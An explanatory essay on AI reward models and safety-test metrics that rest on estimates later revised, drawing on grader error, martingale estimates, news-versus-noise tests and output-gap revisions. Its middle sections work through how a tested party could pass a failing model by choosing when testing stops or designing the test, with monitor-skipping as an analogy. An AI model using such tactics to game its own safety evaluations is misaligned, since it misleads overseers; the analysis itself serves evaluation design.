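# Reward functions and safety metrics that rest on estimates later revised

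## What it means for a reward or a test to rest on an estimate

Many rewards and safety tests depend on a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as how helpful an answer is or how often a model gives harmful ones. People estimate the quantity, act on the estimate, and revise it when more data or a better method becomes available. By then, the model may have been released or the training run may be over. This problem predates AI. Economists, for example, keep revising their estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain, for years after central banks have used early estimates to set interest rates.

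### A release at 0.8%

Suppose a rule allows a developer to release a language model if the model's true rate of harmful answers is below 1%. The developer tests the model on about 880 questions, and a second model, the grader, marks seven of the answers as harmful. The measured rate is 0.8%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points (the typical size of the error from testing a sample instead of every possible question), and the developer releases the model. Months later the developer corrects a fault in the grader and reruns it on the same answers. It now marks twelve as harmful, or 1.4%.

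Whether the release complied depends on which rate the rule means. If it means the rate measured on the day, the release complied, and regrading cannot change that. If it means the best estimate at the time of checking, the model complied at first and later stopped complying, although its answers did not change. Read literally, the rule means the true rate, in which case the developer did not know whether the release complied and still does not, because the new estimate has its own standard error of about 0.4 points and the corrected grader may still make mistakes.

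The original standard error gave no warning of the grader's fault, because it covers only the luck of the draw. The usual error bars for model evaluations assume that the grader's labels are true, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their analysis shows what happens when the labels are wrong. Write θ for the true share of harmful answers, q₁ for the chance that the grader flags a harmful answer, and q₀ for the chance that it passes a harmless one. On average the grader then flags a share

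$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

A measured rate of 0.8% could come from a true rate of 1.4% if the grader catches only 57% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, or from a true rate of 0.3% if it catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200. More test questions would shrink the standard error but would not reduce the error caused by the grader's mistakes in either case.

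A developer who knows q₀ and q₁ can solve the equation for θ:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In practice the developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled, so the corrected rate is also an estimate, and it changes as labels accumulate. Estimating it precisely can take many labels. In one setting Lee and colleagues work through, the grader is right about 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and around 200 human-labelled answers are needed to bring the confidence interval below 10 percentage points, which is ten times the limit in the release example.

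Something close to the example has happened. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the grader in its tests of single harmful requests. The old grader had tended to cluster scores at the extremes of the scale, and Anthropic wrote that the new one catches moderate violations that may previously have passed as harmless. The model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe it and its tests, reported a harmless response rate of 99.17% on the claude.ai website. This rate is the share of harmful requests that the model did not help with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 98.79% for Opus 4.8. The harmful share had risen from 0.83% to 1.21%, crossing the line in the hypothetical rule. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates", so the questions may have changed as well as the grading.

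### Latent quantities, estimates and vintages

The true rate of harmful answers is a latent quantity, which is something a reward or test refers to but nobody can observe directly, so it has to be estimated. Social scientists call the underlying idea a construct. They use measurement models, which *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) defines as statistical models that link unobservable constructs to observable properties. The grader, together with the count of its marks, is a very simple measurement model.

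The real-time estimate is the value computed from what people knew when they made the decision, here 0.8%. A revised estimate is a later value for the same quantity and date, computed with new data or a new method, here 1.4%. A vintage is the set of all estimates published at one date. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes a collection of American economic data with a new vintage every quarter from November 1965. Each vintage contains only the data an analyst would have had in the middle of that quarter, so a researcher can examine a past decision using the data available at the time. A developer who overwrites old test results with new ones can no longer do this.

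An objective is what someone wants to achieve, usually stated in terms of the latent quantity (for example, "few harmful answers"). A metric is the number they compute to track it. A compliance test turns an estimate into a pass or a fail by comparing it with a limit.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. The reward function sets how much reward each outcome earns. In chess, it can simply give one point for a win, and everyone can see who won.

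Nobody can directly observe how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the core of the process as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists the technique among those used in the model's training, along with a variant that uses feedback from AI.

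In the usual set-up the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A leads B by 2, the prediction is 88%. Say the developer collects more comparisons, retrains the reward model and finds a lead of only 0.5: the prediction for the same two answers falls to 62%. The reward has undergone a revision, but the language model has already learned from the earlier score. (Only the gap between scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a change in a raw score need not be a revision at all.)

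Grader error also affects comparisons between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the equation for flagged answers to these comparisons. When the judge is an imperfect model, the raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers one model's answers, which can differ from how often people prefer them.

### Four ways to score the same action

"Ex ante" (before the event) and "ex post" (after the event) can refer to two different contrasts. The first is between judging with only what people knew when they acted and judging with what they learned later as well. The second is between judging a plan and judging its result. Regrading the old answers uses later information to judge the plan, because the model's rate was already fixed on the day of release. A count of users who came to harm measures the result, and with luck it could be zero even for a model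 released with a rate of 1.4%. Early and late versions of that count can also differ, because complaints arrive slowly.

Here, an ex ante judgement scores an action by what people could know or expect when they took it, and an ex post judgement scores it by what they know after its results have appeared. Neither definition specifies which number goes into the score, and there are four candidates.

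| Number used for the score | In the release example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time estimate | 0.8% | Pass |
| Revised estimate | 1.4% | Fail |
| Truth | Unknown | Unknown |
| Truth as expected at the time | About a 75% chance of a rate below 1%, if sampling is the only source of error | Depends on how much risk the rule tolerates |

The truth is available mainly in simulations, where the researcher sets it. Elsewhere it is what the other numbers approximate.

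The truth as expected at the time is the average score over all the true rates that the evidence then allowed, each weighted by its probability. It is easy to confuse with the real-time estimate. The 75% follows from the limit being two thirds of a standard error above the measured rate, assuming no earlier knowledge of the model and a normal sampling error. The normal approximation is rough with only seven harmful answers.

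Now suppose audits had already shown that graders of this kind miss a third of harmful answers and flag no harmless ones. The measured rate is still 0.8% and the release still passes on the real-time estimate, but the expected rate is 1.2%. A developer who knew this and released the model anyway made a bad decision given what was known at the time. If no one could have known about the missed answers, the later figure of 1.4% counts against the estimate much more than against the decision. Some rules allow for uncertainty with a guard band, a margin between the limit and the value at which a test is passed.

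### Where revisions come from

Statistical offices have long experience of sorting revisions by cause. Carson, Khawaja and Morrison (2003), writing at the International Monetary Fund, list eight reasons in *Revisions Policy for Official Statistics*, among them fuller reporting, updated seasonal factors and new classifications. For rewards and tests, four sources cover most of the ground:

- New data. A first figure for bank credit may cover only the largest institutions, and the statistical office revises it when the slower ones report.
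- Corrected data. Anthropic replaced a chart in its Opus 4.5 system card because it showed scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, instead of scores on the semi-private ones.
- A new method. Many countries moved from price and volume measures with fixed weights to measures with chained weights, which changed the results. Anthropic's new grader is the same kind of change.
- A redefined quantity. Countries that adopted the international accounting standard of 1993 began to count software as investment.

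One revision can combine several of these. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, makes major revisions that combine new data, new definitions and better methods. It classifies error corrections separately, as unscheduled revisions.

A new method and a redefined quantity are the hardest to tell apart, and the difference matters for blame. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) separates choosing among constructs from choosing among ways of implementing one, and treats the first as a matter for theory and expertise in the field. Advice on drug doses is a useful example, because Anthropic found it particularly hard to draw the line there between reducing harm and enabling it. If a developer keeps that line fixed and switches to a grader that applies it more accurately, a rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is evidence that the first figure was too low. The same rise is not evidence of an error if the developer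 has moved the line so that more dosing advice counts as harmful, because 0.8% may have been exactly right under the old definition. A real change can involve both. When Anthropic changed the grader for its tests of longer conversations, it also recalibrated a few of the grader's written standards.

### Revision, proxy error and real change

A revision is a new estimate of the same quantity at the same date. A redefinition doesn't fully meet this condition, because it keeps the quantity's name but changes what the name covers. It counts as a revision only because people publish the new figures as replacements for the old. A score can also look wrong in hindsight for reasons other than a revision.

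Some proxies are never corrected. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports how often the model avoids disallowed output on conversations chosen to be difficult, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The figure is useful for comparing models, but it misestimates the harmful rate in ordinary use. Even a perfect grader would not fix this, because the conversations would still be unusually hard. To revise the estimate, someone would have to sample ordinary traffic or work out how the two rates relate. Until someone does, the error will remain, with no revised figure to reveal it.

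Preferences themselves can also change. Imagine a reward model trained on ratings from people who liked long, thorough answers. Two years later, the same people prefer short ones. The old reward model may have estimated their earlier preferences perfectly, while a new one estimates a different quantity, their current preferences. If the raters had liked short answers all along and a faulty form had reversed their recorded choices, the retrained model would be a revision in the strict sense. The same long answer's score would drop in both cases, so to tell them apart, the developer has to go back to the old ratings or ask people what they preferred at the time.

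The environment may change while the standard of judgement stays the same. In the release example, users might find new ways of phrasing harmful requests after release, and the rate of harmful answers might rise from 0.8% to 1.4%. The new rate would match the regraded one, but if the first measurement was accurate, the release would still have complied on the day by the true rate. Regrading the stored answers from the original test with a sound grader distinguishes the two cases. If the rate is still 0.8%, the environment has changed since the test; if it is 1.4%, the original grades were wrong.

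## The mathematics of revision: averages, thresholds and the value of not measuring

When a measured rate is revised from 0.8% to 1.4%, the first measurement may have been done poorly, but even an estimate that makes perfect use of the evidence changes when more evidence arrives. Probability theory limits how such an estimate can change, and we can use that limit to work out how revisions affect different kinds of score.

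### Why a good estimate has no predictable drift

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of an observer estimating the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Before the first toss, the estimate is 25%. After it, the estimate is either 50% or 0%, with equal chances, which still averages 25%. The observer knows that the estimate will change but has no reason to move it in advance.

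The same holds for any estimate that is a conditional mean, which is the average of all the values the latent quantity could have, each weighted by its probability given the available information. Write X for the latent quantity, I₁ for the information available now, and I₂ for the information available later, which includes everything in I₁. The present estimate is m₁ = E[X | I₁] and the later one is m₂ = E[X | I₂]. Then

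$$E[m_2 \mid I_1] = E\big[E[X \mid I_2] \mid I_1\big] = E[X \mid I_1] = m_1.$$

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations. One's current estimate equals the average of the estimates one might later hold, weighted by how likely each is. Successive estimates therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, and the word comes from a family of betting strategies popular in eighteenth-century France.

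Revisions can average zero even when a rise is much more likely than a fall. A forecaster who gives an event a 95% chance will probably revise upwards, to 100%, when the outcome is known. The 5% chance of a 95-point fall exactly balances the 95% chance of a 5-point rise.

The result holds only if the estimate is a mean (a median or a most likely value can drift) and the later information includes the earlier. It also applies to one quantity at one date, so it can fail if the quantity is redefined. Economists call an estimate efficient when nobody can predict its revisions from information available when it was made. Researchers who study agents that learn their own reward functions use the same martingale condition to define when an agent cannot rig what it learns.

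### One quantity, two readings

Let X be how strict a language model is with borderline requests, on a scale where the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation across models is 1. Strictness is normally distributed, so X is N(0,1) before any testing. Each test gives a reading equal to X plus an independent normal error with variance 1. A rule caps strictness at 0.5.

After one reading s₁, the best estimate is m₁ = s₁/2. It lies halfway between the reading and the average model because the reading and the prior knowledge are equally precise. The remaining variance of X is 1/2. After a second reading, the best estimate is m₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/3 and the remaining variance is 1/3. A little algebra gives the revision:

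$$m_2 - m_1 = \frac{s_2 - m_1}{3}.$$

The estimate moves a third of the way towards the new reading. Since the expected value of the new reading is m₁, the expected move is zero. The new reading has variance 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 (uncertainty about X plus the error of the test). Dividing by 3² gives the revision a variance of 1/6, or a standard deviation of about 0.41.

Subtraction gives the same answer, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This is an instance of a general rule. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected squared movement of an efficient estimate equals the expected fall in variance from new information.

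Now suppose the first reading is 0.4, so the estimate is 0.2 and the model passes. The next estimate has about a 23% chance of exceeding 0.5, which would take a rise of more than 0.3, or 0.73 standard deviations. The true value is more spread out than the next estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.71 around 0.2, and has about a 34% chance of already exceeding 0.5. The tester made no mistake in either case, and a regulator who saw a second estimate of 0.6 would have no grounds for calling the first one careless.

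### News and noise

Economists worked out how to test whether published estimates behave this way, using national accounts. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two pure cases. If revisions are news, the first estimate was an efficient forecast of the later one, and the revision reflects new information. If revisions are noise, the first estimate was the later one plus a measurement error, and the revision removes some of that error.

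In the strictness example, whether the revision is news or noise depends on what the tester publishes. If the tester publishes the best estimate after each reading, starting with 0.2, the revision is news. If the tester publishes the raw reading of 0.4 and later the plain average of both readings, the revision is noise. Anyone who knows the set-up can then predict that the published figure will fall, because the second reading will be 0.2 on average, which makes the expected new average 0.3.

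A regression of the revision on the first estimate tells the two apart:

$$\text{revised} - \text{first} = a + b \times \text{first} + \text{error}.$$

Under news, a and b are both zero. Under noise, b is negative, because a high first figure is probably high partly because of error. With raw readings in the example, b is −1/4 for the revision to the two-reading average and −1/2 for the revision to the truth. The spread of the estimates across many models also helps distinguish news from noise. Efficient early estimates are bunched together, so the variance of the best estimates rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and finally to 1 as they approach the truth. The variance of the raw averages falls from 2 to 3/2 and then to 1, because error scatters the early ones too widely.

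The 0.8% rate in the release example is a raw measurement. If comparable models average 1.5%, a developer should expect a repeat test to give a somewhat higher rate, even with a perfect grader. Using raw measurements to pick the best of several models causes a further problem, because the winner's result is probably due in part to luck.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to American gross national product (GNP) from 1976 to 1982. For each quarter they compared five estimates of growth, from one made 15 days before the quarter ended to the figures as of February 1985. They used series with constant definitions so that changes in what counts as GNP would not be mistaken for revisions. The revisions were large. When the first detailed estimate showed no real growth, the final figure had only an 80% chance of falling between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*,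 a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives an average revision of 1.6 percentage points, ignoring sign, for a period in which growth averaged 2.9%.

Yet Mankiw and Shapiro could hardly predict these large revisions. No revision had a statistically significant correlation with the estimates that preceded it. Adding interest rates, stock returns and the season did not improve the predictions, and estimates of nominal growth varied more in later vintages, as they should if revisions reflect news. The one exception was the small revision between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which tended to be upwards. With fewer than 30 quarters of data, the tests could have missed a modest pattern. Some tests on an earlier set of estimates, beginning in 1968, did reject the news hypothesis, which Mankiw and Shapiro thought might be due to imperfect corrections for changed definitions.

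Early figures for the American money stock, by contrast, behaved like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference came from how the two sets of figures were produced. Staff at the statistical agency met to adjust GNP estimates by judgement before publishing them. The Federal Reserve both estimated the money stock and tried to control it, so it may have been reluctant to use discretion in its own figures. An agency that reports unadjusted figures may be easier to trust, but users then have to correct the figures themselves.

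*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same regression to estimates produced by language models. Six models answered questions about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. A second model rated how strongly each one appeared to believe an answer as its reasoning went on, and the researchers regressed each change in belief on the belief before it. The coefficient should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On contested opinions it averaged about 0.10, so two beliefs 50 points apart drift about another 5 points apart with each step.

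Random errors by the rating model cannot easily explain this, because they would push the coefficient below zero, as noise does in GNP figures. On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the finding is a reason to check for drift when a language model supplies the estimate. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's successive answers for a different reason. Beliefs that meet the condition must eventually settle on a limit, which can serve as the model's final view.

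The regression detects drift but not estimates that move too much. To test for excess movement, Augenblick and Rabin compare how much the estimates move with how much uncertainty falls. More than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved their probabilities 20% too much on average. This comparison is possible because a probability itself shows how much uncertainty is left. Estimates of other quantities don't show this, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of them could come from a rational forecaster facing a wide enough range of outcomes. If a developer publishes harm scores on an open-ended scale without their variances, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the scores move too much.

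### What revision does to three kinds of score

Suppose the tester publishes efficient estimates and a score depends on them. The model with an estimate of 0.2 would fare as follows.

| Score | On the first estimate | Average after a second reading | Average if the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the estimate itself | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic penalty: the estimate squared | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
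| Threshold: chance of a pass at 0.5 or below | 100% | 77% | 66% |

A linear score changes by a fixed amount for each unit of the estimate, so it also has the martingale property. Revisions will change individual scores, but on average a developer gains or loses nothing by being scored early. A reward that is linear in an efficient estimate is therefore as good on average as one based on the true value.

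A quadratic penalty suits a quantity with an ideal value, because it punishes deviations in both directions. Here the ideal is 0. Squaring makes large values count disproportionately, so possible rises in the estimate add more to the penalty than equal falls take away. The average penalty after a revision is

$$E[m_2^2 \mid I_1] = m_1^2 + \frac{1}{6}.$$

The penalty grows on average by the variance of the revision, here from 0.04 to 0.21, even if the model's behaviour does not change. Of two equally strict models, the one with fewer tests has the smaller penalty on average.

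With a threshold, by contrast, most revisions leave the result unchanged, but a few reverse it. The model at 0.2 passes now, but it has a 23% chance of failing after one more reading and a 34% chance of failing if testing continues until the truth is known. A model at 0.8 fails now and has the same chances of switching to a pass. These chances depend heavily on the distance from the threshold. After one more reading, a model at 0.45 has a 45% chance of failing, while a model at −1 has a chance of about one in 8,000.

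Revision also changes how many models pass overall. Efficient early estimates bunch around the average, so 76% of models would pass after one reading and 73% after two, compared with 69% if their true strictness were known. A regulator who sets a limit above the average and tests lightly will therefore pass too many models, even though every estimate is as good as the evidence allows. If the regulator relies on a single raw reading instead, too few models pass (64%).

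A scorer can remove the drift by averaging the score over the possible true values, given the evidence at the time, instead of scoring a single estimate. For the quadratic penalty, this adds the remaining variance to the penalty on the estimate. The first figure becomes 0.04 + 1/2 = 0.54, and the average after a second reading is 0.21 + 1/3, which is also 0.54. For the threshold, the model's score becomes its probability of truly complying, here 66%, which is again a martingale. Both scores require a stated uncertainty as well as an estimate.

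### Who wants another measurement

The drift in the table gives developers an incentive to influence when testing stops, even if they cannot bias any reading. A developer whose model stands at 0.2 is certain to pass if testing stops but has a 77% chance of passing after one more test, and so would like testing to end. A developer whose model stands at 0.8 is certain to fail if testing stops but has a 23% chance of passing after one more test, and so would like it to continue. Under the quadratic penalty all developers prefer less testing, and under the linear score they have no preference.

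The failing developer can raise its chance of passing further by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it can order small tests one after another, everyone sees each result, and testing ends as soon as the estimate falls to 0.5. As the tests become very small and very numerous, the chance of eventually passing approaches about 67%. The estimate is still unbiased. In the cases where it never falls to 0.5, it ends at about 1.4 on average, so the overall average remains 0.8. But when testing stops at 0.5, the true value is as likely to be above the limit as below it, so only half of the models that pass, or about a third of all such models, comply.

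*A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) analyses this kind of stopping. In its model, a leader gathers evidence that immediately becomes public, and then someone with different interests makes a decision. The leader has no private information but gains by choosing when to stop gathering evidence. Similarly, a committee chair can call a vote when the discussion has gone the chair's way and otherwise let it continue. If the decision-maker can also gather evidence at a cost, the leader's gain shrinks, and it disappears when that cost is zero. According to a USC news release, competing sources of information also weaken the effect in the version published in 2007. A developer's choice of when to stop testing should therefore have less influence on a regulator that can run its own tests cheaply.

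### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how much a party can gain by designing the measurement. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its result honestly.

The judge never convicts without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of those 60 and convicts them all. The average probability of guilt is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0 = 30%, as the martingale property requires.

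Their general result is that the martingale property is the only restriction. Any set of possible later beliefs that averages to the present belief can result from some honest investigation. A party's possible gain can be found from a graph of its payoff against the other side's belief. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph looks like a string stretched over the top of it. (A concave curve never bends upwards.) The height of the curve at the present belief is the best payoff that any honest investigation can achieve, and the party gains from measurement exactly when the curve lies above the graph there.

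If the payoff is concave, as it is when the quadratic penalty is counted as a loss, the party does best with no disclosure. If the payoff is convex, full disclosure is best. If it is linear, the curve and the graph coincide and measurement makes no difference. A threshold payoff is neither concave nor convex. A party that is passing already has the highest payoff, so measurement cannot help it, but a failing party can gain from a measurement that sometimes brings the estimate just to the limit.

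The same reasoning shows how much the failing developer at 0.8 could gain. The best test for the developer would report only whether strictness is below about 1.28. The answer is yes three quarters of the time, and the best estimate given that answer is exactly 0.5, which passes. A test that revealed the exact strictness would pass the model only 34% of the time. The calculation has to use the whole distribution of possible true values, because a graph of the payoff against the estimate alone would show that a gain is possible but could overstate its size. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) works out which distributions of estimated means a test can produce.

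Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the party reports every result honestly, but they show that the outcome stays the same if it can hide results but not forge them, provided the other side knows what test took place. They point to clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling patients. If a party is less able to commit itself, the persuasion result still gives an upper limit on its gain.

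Air pollution monitoring in the United States offers some evidence that the parties being tested respond to such incentives. States run the monitors that determine whether their counties meet federal limits, and a monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors recorded fewer readings on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City normally captured 88% of its scheduled readings, but that rate fell by 28 percentage points on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Federal officials offered an innocent explanation, that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance before pollution episodes.

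If the shutdowns were deliberate, they involved more than the pure incentive to avoid measurement, because local agencies had their own forecasts of bad air and could skip the particular days that would have raised the average. Skipping those days biases the estimate. A developer in the strictness example has no such foreknowledge. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work on drinking water as an example of the opposite incentive, to measure more. In that work, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found that local agencies took extra tests to avoid appearing to violate a standard.

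### Where the argument stops

All these results assume that the tester's assumptions about the world are correct. Suppose the tester still believes that models have an average strictness of 0, when the average has risen to 0.5. The first reading of 0.4 still gives a published estimate of 0.2, but the right estimate is now 0.45. The second reading will raise the published estimate by about 0.08 on average. The chance that the published estimate crosses the limit is 30% instead of 23%, and the chance that the true strictness already exceeds the limit is 47% instead of 34%. Anyone who knows about the shift can predict the revision, so the estimate is no longer efficient.

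A fault shared by the readings does more damage, because their errors are no longer independent. If the same faulty grader marks both tests, the second reading repeats the first one's mistake. The calculated variance still falls to 1/3, but the tester has learned much less than that drop suggests. The estimate looks stable until someone replaces the grader, and then it can change by far more than the calculated variance suggests. The change from 0.8% to 1.4% in the release example happened this way. A martingale calculation accounts for such a revision only if the tester assigned some probability to a faulty grader beforehand.

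The second assumption is that both sides start from the same beliefs. Suppose a developer is privately convinced that the model's expected strictness is 0, while the regulator's estimate is 0.2. The developer expects the next reading to average 0 and the regulator's estimate to fall by about 0.07. This developer wants more testing even under a linear score, while a passing developer with private doubts about its model wants less. The regulator can then infer something about developers' beliefs from who asks for a test, which never happens in Brocas and Carrillo's model because both sides know the same things.

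People also have to update correctly. Kamenica (2019) defines Bayesian persuasion by its focus on decision-makers who understand how information arises and react to it rationally, but real decision-makers often do not. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If a regulator reacts this way, a failing developer could gain from a stream of small, mildly favourable tests even under a linear score, because each test would move the regulator's estimate further than it should.

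## Economic policy rules built on quantities nobody observes

Economic policy is the best-documented case of decisions based on estimates that are later revised. Central banks set interest rates partly based on estimates of the output gap, and the EU has used these estimates to judge national budgets.

### Potential output, the output gap and the structural balance

Potential output is what an economy would produce if it used its workers, capital and technology at a rate it could sustain. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential output. At a gap of −3, the economy produces 3% less than its potential, usually with high unemployment. A positive gap means the economy is producing more than it can sustain, which tends to push up inflation. Statistical offices measure actual output, but nobody can measure potential output. Economists often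 estimate it by drawing a smooth trend through past output and treating the distance from the trend as the gap.

The structural budget balance uses the gap to correct a government's budget for the business cycle. In a recession, spending rises relative to the size of the economy, so the deficit grows even if the government changes nothing. The European Commission's *Vade Mecum on the Stability and Growth Pact* (2019), a manual on the EU's budget rules, gives this correction:

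$$\text{structural balance} = \frac{\text{budget balance}}{\text{GDP}} - \varepsilon \times \text{output gap} - \text{one-off measures}.$$

The sensitivity ε is the change in the balance, in percentage points of GDP, when the gap changes by one point. It averages 0.5 across the EU and ranges from 0.30 to 0.63. One-off measures include sales of government property and emergency spending after a natural disaster.

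### Revisions as large as the gap

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight standard methods of estimating the American output gap between 1966 and 1997, using the quarterly data vintages that Croushore and Stark had collected. For each quarter, they applied each method to the data available then and kept only its estimate for the most recent quarter. These estimates formed the method's real-time series. They then applied each method once to the data as published in early 2000 to get its final series. The total revision is the difference between the two series.

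To find the cause of the revisions, they built a third series from the data as it stood in 2000, using only the observations up to the quarter in question. This series differs from the real-time one only because the statistical office had revised its output figures, and from the final one only because the final one also uses later observations. The table gives their results for five of the methods, in percentage points except for the last column.

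| Method | Standard deviation of the final gap | Typical total revision | Typical revision from new output figures alone | Quarters in which the real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter (a smooth, bending trend) | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
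| Harvey-Clark model (a trend with drifting growth) | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Kuttner model (also uses inflation) | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 49% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision (the root mean square) was larger than the standard deviation of the final gap. Federal Reserve economists, who combined models with judgement, did no better. Their estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a typical revision of 2.84 points, while the standard deviation of the gap was 2.44.

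The revisions were also highly persistent, with a correlation between one quarter's revision and the next that ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. A method that underestimated the gap therefore usually kept doing so for years. This persistence keeps the errors from averaging out quickly, but it does not by itself make an estimate inefficient, because nobody yet knows last quarter's revision when estimating this quarter's gap.

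Better output figures would have helped only a little, because most of the revision came from re-estimating the trend with later data. For a quarter in the middle of the record, the method can use output from before and after it, but for the latest quarter it has only the output so far. If output has just fallen, it may have dropped temporarily below an unchanged trend, or the trend itself may have slowed, and it takes data from later quarters to tell which. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method put output far below potential, but its final estimate for the same quarter puts output roughly at potential.

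Orphanides and van Norden tested two models that estimate the output gap partly from inflation, which tends to rise when the gap is positive. These models were no more reliable than those without inflation. The inflation equation has to be estimated too, and its coefficients were unstable. The stated error margins were also unreliable. The Kuttner model's calculations implied a typical revision of 1.32 points, a third of the actual size.

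Errors were largest around the peaks of business cycles, when all eight methods underestimated the output gap on average, seven of them by more than 1.5 points. An earlier version of the study, Orphanides and van Norden's *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (1999), points out that policy mistakes do the most harm at such turning points. If later estimates are closer to the truth, the revisions set a lower bound on the real-time error, because the final estimates are still uncertain.

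### Which estimate counts as final

Nobody ever learns the true output gap, so any measure of reliability compares one estimate with another. In 2016 the economists Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd concluded that the Federal Reserve's estimates had become much more reliable. They treated the estimates made in November 1994 as final for 1980–1992, and those made in October 2008 as final for 1994–2006. The typical revision fell from 1.13 times the standard deviation of the final estimates in the first period to 0.53 times in the second.

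Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, repeated the comparison using the December 2016 vintage for both periods. The ratio then fell only from 1.21 to 0.92, which was not statistically significant. But the real-time gaps had been more than 2 points too low on average in the first period, and this bias was gone in the second. Apart from the bias, revisions in the second period were no smaller relative to the gap than in the first.

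Most of the difference between the two verdicts came from a single revision in March 2012, when the Federal Reserve's economists lowered their estimate of potential output after the financial crisis. This raised their estimates of the output gap as far back as 2001. The three largest revisions that Quast and Wolters found all came after recessions, when economists rethink their models. Such revisions can change estimates from as long as two decades earlier. Most purely statistical methods gave similar results with either final vintage, which suggests that the large revisions reflected judgement.

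The newest vintage is not always the best to use as final. Economists may revise an old figure only to fit a new trend, without having learned anything about the earlier period. Quast and Wolters therefore suggest using the first vintage with a substantial revision after the next recession. With that vintage, they still cannot reject the hypothesis that revisions are as large as the gap in both periods.

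Newer methods seem to reduce the problem. In *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020) found that between 1965 and 2018, models using the unemployment rate had typical revisions of 0.50 to 0.56 times the standard deviation of the final gap. The ratio for the Hodrick-Prescott filter was 1.05. Unemployment gives a second indication of the cycle for the latest quarter, where the output trend is least reliable. Barbarino and colleagues also found that the Federal Reserve's own estimates were much more stable after 1997, but the final vintage in that comparison dates from 2013, so the most recent estimates had little time to be revised.

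### The effect on interest rates

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting a central bank's interest rate. With inflation π, an output gap y, an inflation target of 2% and a normal interest rate of 2% after inflation, the rule is

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5y.$$

If inflation is 4% and the central bank estimates an output gap of −4%, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 5%. If economists later revise the gap to zero, the rule gives 7% for the same quarter, so a 4-point error in the gap moved the rate by 2 points.

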